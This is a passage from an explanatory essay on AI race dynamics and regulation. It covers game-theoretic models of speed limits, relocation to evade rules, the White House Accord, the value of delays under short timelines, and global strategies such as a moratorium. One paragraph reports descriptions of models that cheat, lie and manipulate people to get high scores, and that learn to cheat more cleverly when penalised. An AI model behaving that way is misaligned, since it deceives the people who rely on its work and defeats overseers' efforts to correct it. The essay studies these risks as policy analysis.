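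Under this verbal framework, which assigns no numbers to the payoffs, a company is likely to evade a rule by moving when compliance is expensive and moving is cheap. A digital service can move across borders much more easily than a car maker, whose factories a government can seize and whose cars have to pass through ports. For example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could defend the copying as fair use, and Europeans could still use the service.

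Companies can also encourage governments to keep their rules loose. A country that attracts a company's offices gains jobs and tax revenue, while people in other countries bear part of any harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies and led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to offer similar terms.

In the worked game, a rule meant to bind both developers binds neither if both can relocate to avoid it. If only one can relocate, the result is the same as under a rule that binds only its rival. Relocation can therefore remove most of a rule's benefit even if most companies comply, because one Fast developer is enough to win the race.

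Governments have often closed such gaps. American and European competition authorities now act against foreign cartels that raise prices in the US or Europe. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which covers data that American companies store anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues think the threat of such laws is one reason companies evade rules fairly rarely.

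The European Union's AI Act likewise covers providers wherever they are based, if their systems affect the EU market, but it still leaves gaps. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it is unclear whether that law applies to training done elsewhere. Companies therefore have a reason to train their models outside the EU.

Companies can also withhold products from a region that regulates them. Apple and Meta kept some of their newest models out of Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. This protects people there from harms that come from using a product, such as bad medical advice, but does much less to protect them from a catastrophe that would cross borders. In the middle case of the worked game, a region that loses access to the winner's system still faces the full 20% risk and gets none of the benefits.

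### Market access and wider coverage

A large market can nevertheless influence developers outside its borders if it admits only systems from careful ones. Suppose this market accounts for a share m of the prize, and a Fast developer cannot sell there. In the middle case, a developer with a Safe rival gets

0.8 × (1 − m) − 0.4

from Fast and 0.375 from Safe. Mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium once m exceeds about 3%, so even a fairly small market can be enough. If the rival is already Fast, a careful developer needs a stronger incentive. If it could sell to the closed market after losing the race, Safe would be its better choice once that market was worth more than a third of the prize. Under the prior used earlier, in which nobody knows the difficulty, mutual Safe also requires a market of about a third, because a developer that thinks alignment may be easy has more to gain by racing.

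Restricting market access works only if developers mainly want to sell their systems. If winning brings military power, or if a company can profit by using its system internally, closing a market removes only a small part of the prize. The regulator must also be able to tell how a foreign developer built its system, which is harder than testing the finished product.

Access rules are also harder to apply to models that anyone can download. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fast Company Middle East reported. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and published the weights, the numbers needed to run it, so anyone with suitable hardware could use it. This shows that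 a rule for one company may do little to restrict what others release, though the order to Anthropic was not a safety standard and may not have caused Moonshot's release.

Sometimes companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product. This "Brussels effect" is why iPhones outside Europe also have USB-C sockets. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that it will work for AI, because governments consider the technology too important to let another country set the rules. They expect fragmented regulation, with some cooperation among allies. They think broader agreement would become more likely if governments came to see AI as a threat to humanity that required safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

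Extending a rule to general-purpose developers may be easier than extending it to every country, because only a few companies have the data and chips to build the largest AI models, while tens of thousands adapt models. The AI Act already has separate duties for the two groups. Laufer and colleagues' model implies that the duties of general-purpose developers should be demanding enough that they cannot cut safety work they already do. But these developers are also the rivals in the race, and they are based in more than one country. A government that regulates only its own developers can stop them from passing safety work to their customers, but it cannot stop a foreign rival from choosing Fast.

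## How much would a common limit on speed achieve?

A speed limit that binds every developer leaves no unregulated rival to win the race. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates how much danger such a limit could remove. The model covers a critical period that starts when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

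### How speed affects the danger

As in Gan's model of a single company, each developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its pace, but research also speeds up as models improve, because AI helps with it.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes:

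hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every advance. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts both hazards to about 36% of what they would otherwise be, at every later level of capability.

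A hazard of 1% a month adds 12 points to the cumulative hazard over a year, which amounts to an 11% chance of catastrophe. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more knowledge but spends more months there. Slowing therefore reduces the cumulative hazard only if the extra knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months raise it, as happens in Gan's main calculations.

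### Two reasons to hurry

Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. If any developer's system causes a catastrophe, all of them lose what they have at stake. Otherwise each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as a single business. A developer with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

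Developers hurry because each can raise its own chance of winning the prize by reducing its rivals' chances, although the prize gets no bigger. They also hurry because each considers only its own loss, even though its speed endangers all of them. Economists call this second effect an externality.

Suppose one of three developers waits an extra month. Its expected payoff falls by 0.25% because the money arrives later and by 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. If a month's delay by all three would remove V points of cumulative hazard, one developer's delay removes only a third of that, so waiting alone is worthwhile only if V is at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 points. If a common rule makes all three wait, their odds stay the same and each gets the whole reduction, so waiting is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25 points.

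For N developers, the two conditions are

Racing developer: V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Common rule: V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake, here one half.

### What the common rule achieves

Four of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Three companies race through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, the chance falls to about 40%. Gan treats these figures as illustrative judgements, not estimates from data, and also tries a milder scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

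Most of the other inputs, such as the growth of compute and the size of the prize, are Gan's own assumptions. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then sets κ at whatever value makes this an equilibrium. The 18 months and the 75% are therefore assumptions, and the model's results are the effects of a change in a rule or the market.

| | Points of hazard that justify a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
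|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Without the externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The common rule lengthens the critical period from 18 months to 69. In the milder scenario, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. The worked game counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20, so this reduction is worth 4.2 to society, and the reduction in the harsher scenario is worth 13.8. Never building the system is a loss of 5 in that game, so the loss from a delay of a few years should be much smaller than what the rule saves.

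But this limit is drastic. With a research share of 0.06%, development nearly halts at first, and developers make progress later mainly because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months. If the rule may delay completion by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

The share of the danger that the contest explains depends on which force we remove first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If we remove the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the common rule's reduction.

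The order in which we remove the forces matters because they multiply each other. When a developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to that danger. Removing either force ends this multiplication, and the force removed first gets the credit. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%. In the milder scenario it is 44%, so the externality accounts for slightly more than the contest.

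### One cautious developer or many rivals

If one developer adopts the common rule's research share on its own, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as when the same limit binds everyone. Rivals don't always slow down. One developer's restraint improves its rivals' odds, which gives them more to protect, but it can also make an extra month's lead more valuable to them. In Gan's model, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is large compared with the value of each business.

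More developers make the race faster.

| Number of developers | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, so each developer's share of it shrinks as more join. Beyond three developers, this shrinking share causes the whole increase, because the payoff from a month's head start peaks at 2.5% with three developers and falls to 2.4% with four. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, developers may slow down as rivals join. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers, because more systems can fail.

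Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that split a fixed pool of resources. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect building advanced AI to leave them worse off. They do so because they would suffer a catastrophe whether or not they dropped out, as Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy. Below the critical level, extra resources can increase safety work as well as speed, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

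In Polborn's model, by contrast, risk falls as more developers join. Merging developers is therefore a better policy if every system adds its own danger than if, as Polborn assumes, only the most reckless developer matters.

### Publishing research and paying for safety

Publishing research could also remove both forces in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, and each would face the full danger its research added. They would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without being ordered to.

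Real publication would fall short of this because a delay gives the publisher a head start and developers can keep some of their research private. Foreign rivals, which the model omits, could also use the findings. Gan assumes that developers who pool their research advance no faster than one developer working alone at the same average share. If sharing avoided duplicated work, publication could speed up progress.

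Requiring more safety research without a speed limit achieves much less. If every developer must devote 25% of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe under racing falls from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it is 4.1%. Safety research makes progress less dangerous, so developers reduce the danger less by waiting another month, and they raise their capability research from 50% of compute to 75%.

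That uses up all the compute that would otherwise serve customers, which is possible only because the model leaves out the revenue from customers. A real company has to pay for its chips, so it probably could not respond this strongly. When safety research simply becomes more productive, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, checks that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives the reports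 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by arriving a month earlier. Developers would also break a voluntary pledge to go slower, because at the common rule's pace a month's delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 points, far less than the 8.25 points needed to make a developer wait.

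In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States likewise sees nothing in the accord that changes the companies' commercial incentives. The official objects that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. The firmer word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, adds that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

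Even so, the accord could make AI safer without slowing it. In Gan's model, if audits lead developers to do more or better safety research, the danger falls even after developers speed up in response. Developers currently do much of their own safety testing, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that with an outside evaluator, they would no longer be the only judges of their own work. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure told MeriTalk, in *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, that companies already manage financial and cybersecurity risks with similar layers of control. He added that auditors would need to see records of how models were trained and how they behaved after release.

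The accord might also lead to stronger rules. Its text allows for the four layers to become law later, and a new federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Even if the layers became compulsory, developers could still choose their speed. But auditors who could see how a developer used its compute could also check whether it was keeping to a speed limit.

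A speed limit agreed among rivals would raise questions under competition law. The signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may already do so. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that exempting them would be harmless.

### Where the calculation breaks down

If the critical period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more hazard. In a nine-month race, another month of delay removes 11 points of hazard through added knowledge but adds 6.4 through longer exposure. In the 18-month race, the figures are 10.8 and 2.6. In the nine-month race, a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to almost stop or to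 race as fast as possible.

A common rule helps despite this failure. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, developers in the nine-month case put 95% of their compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe is then 77%, compared with 9.8% under a common rule.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month's delay removes only 0.63 percentage points of hazard. Even with no prize to win, developers would wait a month only if that removed at least 0.75 points, so they would put more than half their compute into capability research. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%, below this threshold, although the researchers were not asked about a full-speed race through the critical period.

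The most important assumption is that safety knowledge keeps growing with time. This knowledge cuts the hazard to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be by the end of the 18-month race, and to less than 1/300 by the end of the 69 months. The model does not make later discoveries harder than earlier ones, and half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute. If knowledge grows a quarter more slowly, the common rule still lowers the risk from 89% to 7.4%.

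If knowledge does not grow at all, slowing down only prolongs the danger. Suppose state hazard is 1 point a month and all the advances add a total of 10 points. Over 18 months the hazard comes to 28 points, or a 24% chance of catastrophe. Over 69 months it comes to 79 points, or 55%. A speed limit would therefore increase the risk. In Gan's model, racing developers would not choose to slow down in this case, and a common rule would not require them to.

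The speed limit therefore works best in something like the middle case, where alignment is dangerous to rush but can be solved with time and effort. In a hard case where researchers learn nothing from extra time, slowing the race would only keep dangerous systems in use for longer before the race ended. A ban could still help in that case if it came early enough to stop those systems from being built.

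### Could developers pace themselves?

In Gan's model, developers choose their speed once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time as they race against a rising safety threshold. When they pace themselves, a leader close enough to the threshold holds back while its rival catches up, and both then advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

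Suppose the hazard takes a constant value, λ, whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. The threshold advances at a fraction g of full speed. Then

Pacing is an equilibrium if λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Racing is an equilibrium if λ ≤ (1 − g) × α

The right-hand side of the first condition is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. A firm that paces alone gives up more, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If α is 20% a year, β is 10% and safety advances at half speed, the two thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. Between these thresholds, the firms are in a Stag Hunt. Below 5%, both earn more by racing, so only a binding rule would slow them down, even where the public would gain from a slowdown.

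Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, the thresholds fall to 1% and 2%. But if the danger grows in proportion to the leader's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up.

The two models disagree most when the danger is high. Gan's main scenario has an average hazard of roughly 92% a year. If the hazard were constant and that high, and safety advanced at half speed, Fudenberg and Koh's firms would keep racing only if a firm's own progress multiplied its profits more than sixfold each year. Otherwise the leader, whose system creates all the danger, would gain by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down leaves its two rivals' systems as dangerous as before, so a common rule is still necessary.

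Without a rule, firms also need to see each other's progress quickly to sustain restraint. In the example above, where firms value money a year away about 15% less and the hazard is 5.5% a year, they can sustain pacing only if each discovers the other's progress within about a year. If the hazard is 7%, discovery can take almost five years. Developers now keep their strongest models private for a time, which delays discovery. The accord would not by itself shorten this delay because it does not require developers to publish what auditors find.

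## How do timelines change the answer?

A speed limit gives researchers more time to solve alignment. The value of that time depends on how much they would have had without the limit, and on whether the limit starts soon enough.

### What a delay is worth

A simple model, illustrative like the worked game, shows how the value of a delay varies. Suppose alignment takes θ years of research on average, and T years remain until someone builds AI capable of catastrophe. If the solution is equally likely to come in any month until it arrives, the chance that researchers run out of time is

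exp(−T/θ)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The model treats running out of time as a catastrophe. If θ and T are both three years, the risk is exp(−1), or 37%. A rule that delays the dangerous system by d years lowers the risk by

exp(−T/θ) − exp(−(T + d)/θ)

Suppose three years remain and the rule adds two. If alignment takes six months on average, researchers will almost certainly finish without the rule, so it removes only 0.2 percentage points of risk. If alignment takes 50 years on average, they will probably fail even with the rule, so it removes 3.7 points. If alignment takes three years on average, the rule removes 17.9 points.

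The delay removes the most risk when

θ = d / ln(1 + d/T)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This value always lies between T and T + d, so a delay helps most when the problem takes about as long as the time available. With three years left, the best value of θ for a two-year delay is 3.9 years, and the risk falls by 18.6 points. With ten years left, it is 11.0 years, and the risk falls by only 6.7 points.

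Whether alignment counts as easy or hard therefore depends on the timeline. Each cell in the table gives the risk without a rule, then how many points a two-year delay reduces it by.

| Average time alignment takes | 1 year left | 3 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13.5%, less 13.3 | 0.2%, less 0.2 | 0%, less 0 |
| 3 years | 71.7%, less 34.9 | 36.8%, less 17.9 | 3.6%, less 1.7 |
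| 10 years | 90.5%, less 16.4 | 74.1%, less 13.4 | 36.8%, less 6.7 |
| 50 years | 98.0%, less 3.8 | 94.2%, less 3.7 | 81.9%, less 3.2 |

A problem that takes three years to solve on average is close to the easy case if ten years remain, and a middle case if three remain. If only one year remains, researchers mostly fail to solve the same problem.

In every row, the delay removes more risk when less time is left, because extra time matters only if researchers would otherwise have run out. This affects which regulation would work in the hard case. With one year left and a three-year problem, a rule that only requires careful work would mostly fail, but a two-year delay would halve the risk. With a 50-year problem, that delay would achieve little, and only a very long ban would help.

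In the worked game, a catastrophe is a loss of 20 to society, so each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 0.2. Suppose a two-year delay causes a loss of 1, counting both enforcement and the late arrival of AI's benefits. The delay must then reduce the risk by at least 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. With three years left, it meets that threshold if the average time to solve alignment is between about 1 and 36 years. With ten years left, the range narrows to about 6 to 26 years.

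A regulator that doesn't know the difficulty can average over the cases. If it assigns a probability of 50% to a six-month problem, 30% to a three-year problem and 20% to a 50-year problem, the delay removes 17.9 points on average with one year left, 6.2 with three and 1.2 with ten. At a cost of 1, the delay is worthwhile with one or three years left but not with ten. Two regulators with the same beliefs about alignment could therefore disagree about a delay only because they disagree about timelines.

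### Does a delay bring learning?

The formula assumes that researchers learn as much in a year of delay as in any other year. Opponents of a pause dispute this. When GPT-4 was among the strongest models, they argued that alignment research depends on testing methods and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would confine researchers to models they could already align fairly well. They compared a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose systems to study. In their view, the theory and toy experiments of that period did very little to help align later systems.

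Let k be the share of a normal year's learning that a year of delay brings. The reduction in risk becomes

exp(−T/θ) − exp(−(T + kd)/θ)

With θ and T both at three years and a two-year delay, the reduction falls from 17.9 points when k is 1 to 10.4 when k is a half and 5.6 when k is a quarter. If researchers learn nothing, the reduction is zero. k can also exceed 1, because developers might move staff and computing power from capability research to safety. When k is 1.5, the reduction is 23.3 points.

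The value of k probably depends on when the pause begins. Hubinger's estimates support opponents of an early pause, because by late 2025 developers had done too little of the training he considered most dangerous for researchers to learn much from it. But by late 2026, researchers had much more to study. Christiano and Wiblin describe models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and no proposed fix is reliable yet. Researchers could work on these problems for some time without stronger models, so the objection to a pause is weaker now than it was for GPT-4.

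Opponents also warn that a pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. If chips keep improving while training is stopped, developers can then use all of the improvement at once. At the rate the opponents cite, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause. Researchers would then have less chance to test each generation of AI before the next one arrived.

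Suppose the jump makes b years of researchers' useful work obsolete. The delay then adds kd − b years of learning instead of kd, so the rule raises the risk if b exceeds kd. For example, if a two-year pause adds half a year of learning and the jump wipes out a full year, the risk in the three-year example rises from 36.8% to 43.5%.

One reply is that governments could lift the pause gradually or restrict chips as well as training. The opponents doubt that governments would manage this, because ending a pause would become a political fight and countries outside it would be catching up. Another reply is that less hardware progress accumulates during a short pause. At the rate above, chips would improve only about 1.7-fold in two years. But developers also buy more chips. In Gan's model of the race, total compute doubles every six months, so it would grow 16-fold in two years. A short pause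 therefore avoids a large jump only if it also slows the build-up of hardware.

### How much time is left?

Some forecasts grew much shorter during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading developer would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

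The larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

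The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Their new methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

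Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind this shift. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. It also says that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

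Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly than predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, while METR's estimate comes from Anthropic alone, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

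None of these forecasts gives T directly. An automated researcher might not be capable of causing a catastrophe, but it could shorten the wait for a system that is. T also differs from Gan's critical period and from the length of a race as Han and colleagues define it, which depends on the size of the prize. Given these forecasts, one year is a serious possibility for T in the formula above, and three years or more is still plausible.

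In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer. For example, a regulator that plans only for 2027 might impose a two-year emergency pause and have nothing ready when it ends.

### The lag of law

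A rule that takes effect after T is useless however hard alignment is. One that takes effect earlier may still lose some of its value to the delay. Suppose three years remain, alignment takes three years on average, and a rule halves the speed of development once in force.

| When the law takes effect | Extra time it provides | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3 years | 23.3 points |
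| After 1 year | 2 years | 17.9 points |
| After 2 years | 1 year | 10.4 points |
| After 3 years | None | 0 |

The lag matters even more when nobody knows the timeline. Suppose that one, three and ten years are equally likely, and that alignment again takes three years on average. A two-year pause that can begin within the first year removes 18.2 points of risk on average. If it cannot begin for two years, it comes too late to help on the one-year timeline and removes only 6.5 points. Even a permanent halt that began after two years would remove only 13.5 points, less than the two-year pause that begins within the first year.

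New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how long a law can take to come into force after it is signed. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. During those nine months, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times. The effective date had not changed by the second half of November, when the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

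Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

These laws may arrive in time, even on a short timeline, but they would do little to extend it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They leave d close to zero in the formula. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is 0.6% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer faces the heaviest duties.

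They could still shorten the lag of a stronger rule. From 2027, New York will require the largest developers to register and to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A government that already receives such reports could decide on a pause sooner than one that first had to find out who was building what.

A government must also choose between pausing early, when models may be too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and waiting until a pause would be more informative but might come too late. In the three-year problem with three years left, suppose an early two-year pause brings a quarter of the normal learning and a late one brings all of it. The early pause removes 5.6 points of risk. The late one removes 17.9 points if it starts in time, so the early pause is better only if the late one has less than about a 32% chance of starting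 in time.

Christiano's proposal would reduce the need to choose between slowing down now and slowing down later. In his November 2026 lectures, he argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply when it matters most. Such a slowdown could be worthwhile even if researchers learned little about alignment from it, provided it made a later pause much more likely to start in time. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. Companies could begin such a pause without waiting for legislation, but they would need to trust their rivals to pause too.

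### Three global strategies

SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare three broad approaches across different timelines and levels of difficulty.

- **Cooperative development** uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead. Those developers use aligned AI to strengthen defences against dangerous systems.
- **Strategic advantage** means that the United States or a group of allies takes effective control of its AI companies and tries to win the race.
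- **A global moratorium** limits large training runs and the supply of chips worldwide until researchers have better safeguards.

The comparison is based on the authors' judgement, not a calculated equilibrium. It assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. It uses the ten-level scale of alignment difficulty, with the same division into easy, middle and hard. The table shows the main pattern.

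| Difficulty | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Middle | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development, or strategic advantage at some levels | Cooperative development |
| Hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

With enough time, cooperative development ranks first even in the hard case, because researchers may find a new approach and governments can build institutions gradually. When alignment is easy and time is short, the authors choose strategic advantage because of dangers that the delay formula leaves out. If many groups could soon build powerful AI, some might use it for attacks before anyone had prepared defences, and the authors think a single dominant project could prevent this. A reader objected that the strategy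 speeds up the race and makes sense only for a country confident of winning. The authors agreed that this was a serious drawback, but argued that all three strategies carry enormous risks.

SammyDMartin and colleagues treat an arrival date of 2027 as an extremely short timeline, and lean towards a moratorium in that case even if alignment is fairly easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. When they published their analysis in December 2024, that date was at the near end of their range of about three years to more than thirty. Two years later, Lifland and colleagues consider a superhuman AI researcher likely by then. But SammyDMartin and colleagues also think a moratorium is the hardest of the three strategies to bring about, and the short timelines that make it most valuable also make it harder to start, because governments need time to agree on one.

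Commenters also disagree about how long a moratorium could last. One thought that stopping large training runs would gain a year or two at most, because more efficient methods would eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Another replied that superintelligence would need a huge project for many years before it could run on a few consumer chips, and that governments could control computing hardware much as they control the ingredients of illegal drugs. If the first commenter is right, a moratorium would still be valuable on a short timeline. With one year left, a two-year delay reduces the risk from a three-year problem by 34.9 points.

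Each cell in the table assumes a known timeline and difficulty. Another reader argued that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, since misaligned AI would do far more harm than a delay. One author agreed that a full probability distribution would probably favour a moratorium more than the table does, especially with substantial weight on short timelines or hard alignment. But the author added that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because careful developers would lose their lead and with it the chance to build defences.

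In the worked game, suppose a failed ban leaves both developers racing without a safety rule, and the attempt still lowers society's payoff by 0.3. With the earlier pessimist's prior, which puts 70% on the hard case, attempting a ban is better than imposing the safety rule if the ban has more than about a 9% chance of holding. If the hard case instead has a probability of 30%, and the other two cases stay in a ratio of five to three, the ban needs more than a 54% chance.

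A regulator can also switch strategies as it learns more. The authors regard cooperative development as the most flexible strategy, since governments can gradually tighten its rules into a moratorium. A country that has spent years racing its rivals would find it much harder to persuade them to stop. This flexibility is a strong reason to begin with cooperation on a long timeline, but on a short one, a regulator may only have time to carry out the strategy it starts with.
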